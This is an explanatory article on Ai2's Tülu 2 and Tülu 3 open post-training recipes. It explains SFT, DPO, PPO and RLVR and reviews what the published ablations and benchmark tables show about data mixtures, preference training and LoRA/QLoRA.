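# The Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 open post-training recipes and what their ablations found

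## What are the Tülu recipes, and what can an ablation show?

Tülu is a series of open recipes for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, published the first in June 2023 and named it after a hybrid camel. Each recipe sets out the training stages, the data for each stage and the settings. The Tülu papers also include many controlled comparisons, in which the researchers changed one ingredient, retrained the model and published the new scores. Companies that build commercial assistants rarely publish such comparisons, so the Tülu papers are among the few public sources of evidence about how each part of a training pipeline affects a model's abilities.

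### One prompt through three kinds of training

A language model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Suppose a user gives the base model the prompt "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many does she sell in all? Answer in exactly two sentences." The model may well continue with a second exercise about a baker, since textbook exercises tend to follow one another. Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant.

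Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The training set pairs the prompt with an example response, for instance "She sells 6 loaves in the afternoon. That makes 18 in all." The model learns to reproduce the response token by token. In the first Tülu paper, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, wrote the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$L = -\sum_{j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

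Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the conversation, $t_{<j}$ is all the tokens before it, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to $t_j$, and $Y$ is the set of token positions in the assistant's responses. The user's tokens serve as context but add no terms to the loss. Special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

SFT gives the model one response to imitate. Preference training adds information about which of two plausible responses is better. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the baker example, the chosen response might give 18 in two sentences and the rejected one might do so in a rambling paragraph. Either human annotators or an LLM judge (a language model that rates or compares responses in place of a human) can mark the responses. In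 *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) sampled responses to each prompt from four models and had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random response with a lower average became the rejected one.

In the last stage of Tülu 3, the model writes its own answers to the baker prompt, and a program compares the final number with 18. The model gets a fixed reward if they match and nothing otherwise. Lambert and colleagues named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It suits only prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or an instruction to write exactly two sentences.

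### The objective behind PPO and DPO

Preference training can follow either of two routes, and both begin from the same mathematics. A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give any response a numerical score. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give its loss, which for a single pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\right)$$

The symbols $x$, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. $R(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to response $y$, and training lowers the average loss over all the pairs. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the judge prefers the chosen response. If the chosen response scores 2 higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding a constant to every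 score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the gap.

The assistant then trains to earn high scores without moving too far from where it began. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a set of prompts and the responses the policy generates for them. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from, usually the SFT model. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they agree. The second term is the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$. It is included because a reward model only approximates quality, and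 without a penalty the policy can drift towards odd responses that happen to score well. Overoptimisation means that the training reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) optimizes this objective with reinforcement learning. During training, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy in small steps to make the better-scoring responses more likely. PPO also trains another network, the value model, to predict the expected score, and judges responses against that prediction.

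Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids both the reward model and the generation of new responses. For any given reward, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form: $\pi^*(y|x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

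The next step is to put this expression into the reward model's loss. The term with $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels. With the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is the standard DPO loss, again for a single pair:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right]\right)$$

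The first fraction measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected one. At the start both fractions equal 1, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the first fraction rises relative to the second, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Tülu 3 uses a length-normalised version, which divides each log-ratio by the response's length in tokens.

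DPO is simpler to run than PPO and takes less compute. PPO needs a reward model and a value model in addition to the policy and its reference, and it spends much of its time generating text. It always trains on the policy's current responses, but its feedback is only as good as the reward model. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, which may be off-policy (written by other models) or on-policy (written by the model's own starting checkpoint), so it gets no feedback on new kinds of responses that the model starts to produce during training. Ivison and colleagues suggested in the 2024 study that this may limit exploration and so hurt the result.

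### What the benchmarks measure

The comparisons use benchmark scores from 0 to 100. Differences between scores are given in points, so a rise from 40 to 44 is reported as 4 points rather than 10 percent. The table lists the seven benchmarks that matter most for the comparisons. Five were already in the first Tülu paper. Ivison and colleagues added IFEval in 2024, and Lambert and colleagues added MATH for Tülu 3.

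| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Factual knowledge, through multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary to professional level |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic reasoning in grade-school word problems |
| MATH | Harder mathematics, drawn from school competitions |
| HumanEval | Writing a short Python function that passes a set of tests |
| IFEval | Obeying instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs |
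| AlpacaEval | How often an LLM judge prefers the model's response to a reference model's, on 805 open-ended requests |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding false statements that rest on common misconceptions |

AlpacaEval scores need the most caution to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that they correlated strongly with the average number of unique tokens in a model's responses, so a model can raise its score by writing longer responses. AlpacaEval 2, the version used in the Tülu 3 results, corrects its win rate for length.

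For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues split their benchmarks into a development suite, which they used to guide their decisions, and an unseen suite, whose scores they did not look at while developing the models. All seven benchmarks in the table belong to the development suite.

### From Tülu 1 to Tülu 3.1

Wang and colleagues trained Tülu 1 on instruction data only, without reinforcement learning, because open resources for reinforcement learning were still rare. To find out which public instruction datasets were worth training on, they fine-tuned LLaMA 13B, a base model from Meta, on each of twelve datasets separately and then on mixtures. The table shows results for the base model, the five datasets that gave the best score of the twelve on at least one test, and the best mixture. BBH is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and TydiQA tests question answering in 11 languages.

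| Test | Base model | SuperNI | CoT | Flan V2 | GPT4-Alpaca | ShareGPT | Mixture of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.7 | 44.2 | 50.6 | 46.9 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 4.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 16.5 | 27.0 | 40.5 |
| BBH | 39.3 | 4.5 | 41.9 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 43.3 |
| TydiQA | 43.2 | 50.2 | 47.8 | 47.2 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 45.6 |
| HumanEval | 28.6 | 12.9 | 23.7 | 16.8 | 36.6 | 34.1 | 35.9 |
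| AlpacaEval | – | 4.2 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 56.5 |
| Average | – | 20.9 | 33.9 | 29.8 | 37.6 | 42.0 | 45.2 |

No single dataset was best for every skill. ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared online, came first on AlpacaEval and nearly last on TydiQA. SuperNI, built from older language-processing tasks with short answers, came first on TydiQA but sharply lowered the model's reasoning scores. The mixture had the highest average but led on only two of the six tests. On one of them, GSM8K, it beat CoT by half a point. The GSM8K scores all fall on half-points, as they would on a sample of 200 questions, so that lead amounts to a single problem.

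The table does not cleanly isolate the effect of the kind of data, because the twelve datasets also varied in size, from about 15,000 to 210,000 examples. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later noted that CoT, a set of worked step-by-step solutions, includes GSM8K's own training problems, which could explain its large gain on GSM8K. The broad finding still holds despite both problems, because the differences between datasets are so large. That finding set the pattern for the rest of the series, in which the researchers mix datasets and then work out what each one contributes.

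*Camels in a Changing Climate* introduced Tülu 2 in November 2023. The new recipe moved to Llama 2 base models, changed the instruction mixture and cut it from 490,445 examples to 326,154, and added DPO, making it the first in the series to use preference data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* followed in June 2024. It used the 13B Tülu 2 model as a fixed starting point and varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. Ai2 published the resulting models as Tülu 2.5.

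Ai2 released Tülu 3 on 21 November 2024 with 8B and 70B models built on Llama 3.1, and later added a 405B model. The recipe kept SFT and DPO, enlarged the data for both, and introduced RLVR. Ai2 used a revision, Tülu 3.1, to post-train a 32B model in the family described on its *OLMo 2* page. It also uses the name for a different kind of system. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, dated 1 December 2026, presents a 4B agent that searches for documents and synthesises answers from them.

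The Tülu papers compare their scores with models of 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have since overtaken. Tülu 3 70B scored 63.0 on MATH. A year later, in Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), a reasoning model less than half that size scored 96.1. Ai2's current general-purpose models are Olmo 3, released in November 2025, and the 32B Olmo 3.1 models, released that December. Ai2 announced no successor among its releases from August to November 2026. Its newer language models serve narrower research purposes. Ai2 (2026) released the 7B Olmo Hybrid in March to test a different architecture, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November, covers five small base models. The Tülu comparisons are still of some practical interest because Olmo 3 also goes through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

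### What "fully open" covers

Many developers release only a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model or train it further, but outsiders cannot trace a behaviour to the data that produced it, or repeat the training with one dataset removed. Lambert and colleagues noted that on 20 November 2024 none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by user votes, had released its post-training data.

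For Tülu 3, Ai2 published the instruction and preference datasets, the RLVR prompts, the training and evaluation code, and the tool for removing benchmark questions from training data. It also released a checkpoint after each stage, so another group can try a different preference method on the SFT model without repeating the earlier work. The released code includes algorithms that the team considered but did not adopt. The paper also reports methods that failed, partly to show other open projects what did not work.

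Two parts of the Tülu pipeline remain closed. The models are trained from Llama base models, whose pretraining data Meta has not published. GPT-4o, a closed model, wrote many of the training responses and judged the preference pairs. An outside group can therefore retrain Tülu 3 from the published data but cannot regenerate that data with open tools alone. Olmo 3 removes the first limit by using a base model with public pretraining data. For Olmo 3, Ai2 reserves "fully open" for base models with public training data, code and weights, while for Tülu the phrase covers only post-training.

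### What an ablation can establish

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a recipe and hold the rest fixed. If the score moves by more than it varies between repeated runs of the same recipe, the change to the recipe is the likely cause. Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B SFT model without its mathematics datasets. Its GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell only from 12.4 to 12.0. This is good evidence that the mathematics data improved mathematical ability in this mixture and on this base model. However, the rest of the recipe was not entirely fixed, because the mathematics datasets supplied over a third of the SFT prompts, and a model trained without them for the same number of passes takes fewer training steps.

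Removing one component shows much less about how components work together. Another run left out the persona data, synthetic prompts that GPT-4o wrote from the viewpoint of many invented characters. These included about 220,000 mathematics problems, yet the GSM8K score rose slightly without them, to 76.8. It is more likely that the remaining mathematics sets taught the same skill than that the persona problems were useless for GSM8K. Testing whether the persona problems could teach that skill on their own would require a run that includes them but leaves out the other mathematics sets. Removing one group at a time from the full mixture never produces that run.

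Two components allow four recipes: both, either one alone, or neither. Two components interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present, and measuring the interaction requires running all four recipes. Ten components allow 1,024 recipes. Fine-tuning the 70B model once on the SFT data took 50 hours on 64 GPUs, so nobody runs all 1,024.

Lambert and colleagues did run one small grid of this kind. They trained the 70B model with DPO on two preference mixtures, each at two learning rates (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights), and recorded the average score:

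| Preference data | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| Mix 1 | 72.74 | 71.17 |
| Mix 2 | 71.14 | 74.35 |

At the higher rate Mix 1 is ahead by 1.60 points, and at the lower rate Mix 2 is ahead by 3.18. A team that compared the mixtures only at the higher rate would have picked the wrong one. The 1.60-point gap may be noise, though. The same researchers ran the 70B SFT three times, changing only the random seed, and got average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. DPO runs may vary less, but the grid has only one score per cell, so it can't show how much they vary.

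The order in which researchers make their choices matters for the same reason. In the 2024 study, Ivison and colleagues first ranked preference datasets by training on them with DPO, then compared DPO with PPO on five datasets, most of them chosen for their place in that ranking. A dataset that worked well with PPO but badly with DPO would probably have been excluded before anyone tried it with PPO. They found the largest gains from preference data, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and then the prompts. But they measured these gains along one sequence of choices from one starting model, and another sequence might have given a different order.

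## What did Tülu 2 establish about data, DPO and cheap fine-tuning?

In the Tülu 2 paper, Ivison and colleagues compared the new instruction mixture with the old one, trained a code-specialised base model on the new mixture, added DPO after SFT, and tried an SFT method that needs fewer computing resources. They used Llama 2 models with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters, so their results show whether an effect holds as models grow. They report one score per recipe and no repeated runs, so small differences may be noise.

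### The new instruction mixture

| Source | First mixture | Tülu 2 mixture | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 168,864 | 114,046 | Conversations with chatbots that users shared online |
| FLAN v2 | 100,000 | 50,000 | Older language-processing tasks phrased as instructions |
| CoT | 100,000 | 50,000 | Worked step-by-step solutions |
| WizardLM | – | 30,000 | Model-written tasks of increasing complexity |
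| Open-Orca | – | 30,000 | FLAN tasks with explanations by GPT-4 |
| Code-Alpaca | 20,022 | 20,022 | Model-written coding tasks |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 52,002 | 20,000 | General requests answered by GPT-4 |
| Open Assistant | 34,795 | 7,708 | Human-written conversations, now only the highest-rated replies |
| Science literature | – | 7,544 | Questions, fact-checking and summaries based on research papers |
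| LIMA | – | 1,030 | A small, carefully curated set |
| Hardcoded | – | 140 | Answers about the model's own name and developers |
| Dolly | 15,011 | – | Human-written requests and answers |

The new sources add up to 330,490 examples. A final filter removed those that mentioned other AI systems, such as GPT-4 or Claude, and left 326,154, about a third fewer than in the first mixture. The share of responses written by language models rose from about half in the first mixture to about 65 percent in the second.

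Ivison and colleagues also raised the maximum length of a training example from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. The old limit would have truncated 63,900 examples in the new mixture, while the new one truncated only 20. The team splits long conversations into blocks and made the new blocks about twice as long, which probably explains the smaller ShareGPT count more than any reduction in text does.

The next table gives scores for the first mixture, then the new one, on the same Llama 2 base models. ToxiGen is the percentage of toxic responses to prompts designed to elicit hateful text, so lower is better. The average uses 100 minus this percentage.

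| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 49.2 → 50.4 | 52.3 → 55.4 | 67.3 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 37.0 → 34.0 | 53.0 → 46.0 | 74.5 → 73.0 |
| BBH | 44.2 → 48.5 | 50.6 → 49.5 | 67.5 → 68.4 |
| TydiQA | 52.9 → 46.4 | 58.8 → 53.2 | 56.8 → 53.6 |
| HumanEval | 33.9 → 36.9 | 38.9 → 49.0 | 65.4 → 68.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 64.5 → 73.9 | 67.7 → 78.9 | 82.8 → 86.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.8 → 50.2 | 45.3 → 55.8 | 57.9 → 62.2 |
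| ToxiGen | 39.9 → 7.0 | 18.7 → 1.7 | 0.0 → 0.5 |
| Average | 47.8 → 54.2 | 56.0 → 60.8 | 71.5 → 72.4 |

GSM8K and TydiQA scores fell at every model size. Ivison and colleagues attribute the GSM8K drop to halving the CoT data, which includes GSM8K training problems. The TydiQA drop is consistent with the single-dataset runs for Tülu 1, in which FLAN and CoT raised the score above the base model's, while ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca lowered it. The Tülu 2 mixture has fewer FLAN and CoT examples and a larger share of chat data.

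The average gain shrank from 6.4 points at 7B to 4.8 at 13B and 0.9 at 70B. Ivison and colleagues suggested that the quality of instruction data may matter less as models become larger or more capable. The evidence is thin, because much of the trend comes from ToxiGen. At 7B the toxicity score improved by 32.9 points, which accounts for 4.1 points of the 6.4-point average gain. At 70B the first mixture had already brought toxicity to zero, so no improvement was possible. Without ToxiGen, the average gains are 2.5, 3.0 and 1.1 points. The 70B gain is still the smallest, but the gain no longer falls between 7B and 13B.

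The comparison may also combine the effects of the new mixture and a longer context. On five tests, the 7B scores for the old mixture are within 0.1 points of those Wang and colleagues had already published for Llama 2 7B. The team therefore probably reused that earlier model, which was trained with a shorter limit of 2,048 tokens.

### The same mixture on a code model

Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta pretrained further on code. Ivison and colleagues trained it on the Tülu 2 mixture to make Code Tülu 2. They counted a HumanEval problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts passed the tests.

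| Test | Tülu 2 7B | Code Tülu 2 7B | Tülu 2 13B | Code Tülu 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 36.9 | 68.9 | 49.0 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 | 58.0 | 78.9 | 64.1 |
| MMLU | 50.4 | 43.7 | 55.4 | 45.9 |
| TydiQA | 46.4 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 55.7 |

The 7B code model matched the 70B Tülu 2 model with DPO on HumanEval. It lost about 16 points on AlpacaEval and 7 on MMLU. No change to the instruction mixture in the previous table moved HumanEval by close to 32 points, so the choice of base model mattered far more for coding.

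Extra pretraining on code does not by itself explain Code Tülu 2's weaker chat scores. Code Llama Instruct, Meta's assistant built on the same 7B code model, scored 71.9 on AlpacaEval, almost 14 points higher. Meta trained it on a private dataset, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the data made the difference.

### DPO up to 70B

For the preference stage, Ivison and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with responses from several models and ratings by GPT-4. They copied the settings of Zephyr-Beta, a 7B chat model from another group, and trained for three epochs (passes over the data) with β at 0.1. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, which was one-fortieth of the SFT rate at 7B and 13B and one-twentieth at 70B. They said training needed a rate this low to be stable. The 70B run took about seven days on a 512-core TPU v3 system. They described it as the first stable use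 of DPO on a model of that size, and the settings chosen for a 7B model had worked without adjustment.

The effect on the benchmarks was uneven:

| Change after DPO, in points | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | +11.2 | +10.6 | +8.5 |
| TydiQA | −1.9 | −13.5 | −17.8 |
| MMLU | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| GSM8K | +0.5 | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| BBH | −3.0 | −0.1 | −2.4 |
| HumanEval | +3.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
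| Toxic responses (ToxiGen) | −6.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Published overall average | +1.6 | +0.1 | −1.7 |

The paper reports an average of 56.3 for the 7B DPO model, but the model's seven scores average 57.1, so the gain should be 2.4 points instead of 1.6. The team left TruthfulQA out of these averages because UltraFeedback contains some of its prompts.

GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval responses, and its known bias toward long answers casts some doubt on the gains. DPO lengthened the average response by 15 percent at 7B, 37 percent at 13B and 40 percent at 70B. Length cannot be the whole explanation, since the 7B model had the smallest increase in length but the largest gain in win rate. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the 13B model rose from 6.70 to 7.00 and the 70B model from 7.49 to 7.89. The 7B model fell from 6.30 to 6.27, so only the two larger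 models improved on both tests.

TydiQA scores fell most in the largest model. The Llama 2 70B base model scored 62.6, SFT lowered this to 53.6, and DPO lowered it again to 35.8. Ivison and colleagues pointed out that both training sets are mostly English, so DPO may have moved the model's answers in other languages further from its training data. The scoring method may also explain the drop. TydiQA gives the model a passage and measures how much the words of its answer overlap with a short reference answer. A correct answer written as a full sentence therefore loses marks, and DPO made the models wordier. The paper has no test that separates these explanations.

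Using multilingual preference data can avoid at least some of the harm, so a loss of multilingual ability is not inherent to DPO. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) applied DPO with such data to Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, and the model's score on a multilingual version of MMLU went from 48.2 to 48.5. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so wordier answers could still have caused part of the TydiQA drop.

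### Why the verdict depends on the average

With seven tests in the average, each counts for a seventh of the result, and two of them moved far more than the rest. Recomputing the average change from the published scores shows how much depends on those two:

| Tests in the average | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | +2.4 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| Without TydiQA | +3.1 | +2.4 | +1.0 |
| Without AlpacaEval | +0.9 | −1.6 | −3.4 |
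| Without either | +1.5 | +0.8 | −0.5 |

A developer of an English-language chatbot could reasonably use the row without TydiQA and conclude that DPO helps at every size. If AlpacaEval is left out instead, DPO lowers the average scores of the two larger models. If both are left out, DPO has a small average effect on the five remaining tests.

The 2024 study gives a real example of the same effect. Ivison and colleagues again applied DPO with UltraFeedback to Tülu 2 13B. Nearly the same training had produced "no change" in the earlier paper, but this time the average rose by 4.2 points, from 56.8 to 61.0. The new average covered six categories and included no multilingual test. Truthfulness and instruction-following accounted for about 3.6 of the 4.2 points. The team also used a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, so the choice of benchmarks may not explain the whole difference between the papers.

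### QLoRA against full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and it needs much more memory than running the model does. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank $r$ of 64, $B$ is 4,096 by 64 and $A$ is 64 by 4,096, so together they hold 0.5 million, about 3 percent as many. The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale of the addition. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model. QLoRA also compresses the frozen $W$ to a few bits per weight, which saves more memory.

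Ivison and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the Tülu 2 mixture with QLoRA and compared them with the fully fine-tuned models before DPO. Each cell lists the full fine-tuning result first and the QLoRA result second.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 / 56.1 | 78.9 / 65.6 | 86.6 / 78.6 |
| GSM8K | 34.0 / 20.5 | 46.0 / 36.0 | 73.0 / 64.5 |
| HumanEval | 36.9 / 31.7 | 49.0 / 39.1 | 68.5 / 66.9 |
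| MMLU | 50.4 / 48.8 | 55.4 / 54.6 | 67.3 / 67.4 |
| TydiQA | 46.4 / 49.2 | 53.2 / 54.6 | 53.6 / 60.9 |
| Average of eight tests | 54.2 / 47.7 | 60.8 / 57.2 | 72.4 / 71.0 |

QLoRA came close to full fine-tuning on MMLU and beat it on TydiQA, where it stayed nearer to the base model's score, but it fell well short on AlpacaEval and GSM8K. The gap in average score shrank from 6.5 points at 7B to 3.6 at 13B and 1.4 at 70B. The paper's QLoRA table lists averages of 53.0 and 73.4 for the fully fine-tuned 7B and 70B models, which conflict with its comparison of the mixtures. The gaps given here use the averages from that comparison, whose 70B figure agrees with the individual scores. Because of these results, the team did not try QLoRA in the preference stage.

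The two methods also differed in their training settings. The QLoRA runs made five passes over the data with examples of up to 4,096 tokens, while full fine-tuning made two passes with up to 8,192 tokens. QLoRA used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ at every model size, which was five times the full fine-tuning rate at 7B and 13B but ten times the rate at 70B, so a better-matched learning rate could explain part of the narrowing. Ivison and colleagues had tried several QLoRA settings in smaller experiments and kept the best that fitted within their available compute.

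### Does the QLoRA result still stand?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) checked this directly by training Llama 2 7B on the same Tülu 2 mixture with full fine-tuning and with uncompressed LoRA, after searching for a good learning rate for each. The scale factor $\alpha/r$ was 2, eight times the value in the Tülu 2 runs. On MT-Bench, every LoRA model came within one standard error of full fine-tuning. On GSM8K, the best LoRA model, at rank 256, scored 33.5, against 32.4 for the best fully fine-tuned model. At rank 64, the rank used in the Tülu 2 experiment, LoRA scored 29.5, about 3 points below full fine-tuning, whereas QLoRA had been 13.5 points below. LoRA needed four passes over the data to reach its best results, twice as many as full fine-tuning.

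Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, describes when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass on the Tülu 3 data and searched for the best learning rate for each condition. High-rank LoRA reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning if it covered all the layers and had enough capacity for the dataset. Its best learning rate was about ten times higher. In some settings, LoRA fell behind with large batches, whatever its rank. For reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. The company attributed this to a single reward carrying much less information than a full example response.

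*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) later compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on four customer datasets and nine models from 0.6B to 32B parameters. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model. The gap narrowed as models grew, as it had in Tülu 2. Each run used only 5,000 examples, so the adapters did not need much capacity.

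In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 30 percent of 64 earlier studies of LoRA variants had tuned the learning rate. When they tuned it for plain LoRA and nine variants, the best scores were within 1 to 2 percent of one another. A gap measured at one learning rate may therefore be poor evidence of a difference between the methods. They compared versions of LoRA with each other, so their result applies to full fine-tuning only indirectly.

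LoRA still has a limit when a model has a great deal to learn. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports that no version of LoRA, even at rank 256, surpassed full fine-tuning in training a 7B mathematics model on 350,000 long reasoning traces. Biderman and colleagues had found a similar limit when training on 20 billion tokens of code.

So for instruction data like Tülu's, the large gap found in 2023 applies to one QLoRA configuration, not to low-rank training in general. The AlpacaEval part of the finding is less settled. Biderman and colleagues measured chat quality only on the 80 MT-Bench conversations, where scores vary widely, and Thinking Machines measured loss on the supervised data. O'Neill and colleagues found that runs with lower loss were judged to give better answers when they used the same method, but they did not test whether a LoRA model and a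 fully fine-tuned model with equal loss give equally good answers.

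## How much did each training stage of Tülu 3 contribute?

Tülu 2 ended with DPO, and Tülu 3 added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) after it. Lambert and colleagues scored the model on their development suite after each training stage. DPO raised the average score by 2.7 to 4.1 points, depending on model size, and RLVR raised it by at most 1.0 point. The new instruction data for SFT had a larger effect than either.

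### What goes into each stage and what comes out

| Stage | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt curation | Public datasets and prompts written by GPT-4o | Checks on licences and on overlap with benchmarks | A pool of 23.3 million prompts |
| SFT | Llama 3.1 base model; 939,344 prompts with responses | Two passes over the data | SFT model |
| DPO | SFT model; 271,409 preference pairs at 8B, 334,302 at 70B | One pass of length-normalised DPO | DPO model |
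| RLVR | DPO model; 29,946 prompts with checkable answers | PPO, with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise | Final model |

The pool included 22 million prompts from OpenMathInstruct 2, a mathematics collection, but the team used only 50,000 of them for SFT. The team left out ShareGPT, a main source for the first two Tülu mixtures, because the users who shared those conversations had not agreed to let them be used in training. The team replaced it with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

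The researchers also searched the pool for benchmark questions. They counted a test question as overlapping with a training prompt if more than half of its tokens fell within eight-token sequences that also occurred in the prompt. They considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2 percent of the questions in any benchmark. They dropped every dataset that was contaminated with the unseen suite. If a dataset was contaminated with the development suite, they dropped it when the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed only the matching examples. For instance, they removed 11.3 percent of the examples in NuminaMath-TIR, a set of worked mathematics problems.

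Mathematics made up 36 percent of the SFT prompts and coding 15 percent. General conversation, safety, knowledge and multilingual data were 11 or 12 percent each, and the remaining 3 percent were prompts with checkable constraints. The team kept an existing response if a person or a frontier model had written it, and GPT-4o wrote most of the others. The DPO stage reused many of the SFT prompts and added new ones.

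The RLVR prompts came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and from instructions with the kinds of constraints that IFEval tests. RLVR therefore trained the model on prompts similar to those in three development benchmarks. For the 405B model, the team used only the MATH problems, because the model already scored about 94 on GSM8K and the constraint prompts had helped little in early runs.

### Average scores and the benchmarks behind them

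| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Gain from DPO | Gain from RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | +4.1 | +0.4 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | +3.6 | 0.0 |
| 405B, without safety | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 | +2.7 | +1.0 |

The 8B and 70B averages cover twelve tests. The 405B average covers nine, since it also lacks TruthfulQA and DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic. Averaged over the same nine tests, the gains at 8B, 70B and 405B were 5.0, 4.4 and 2.7 points from DPO and 0.8, 0.1 and 1.0 points from RLVR. DPO added less at larger sizes, while the RLVR gains showed no clear trend. The comparison is approximate because three of the nine tests used different prompts at 405B.

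The next table gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn. PopQA asks factual questions about little-known people, places and things.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 → 56.1 → 55.0 | 55.7 → 67.9 → 67.6 | – |
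| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
| BBH | 69.7 → 68.7 → 69.0 | 82.6 → 84.8 → 85.0 | 88.0 → 88.8 → 88.6 |
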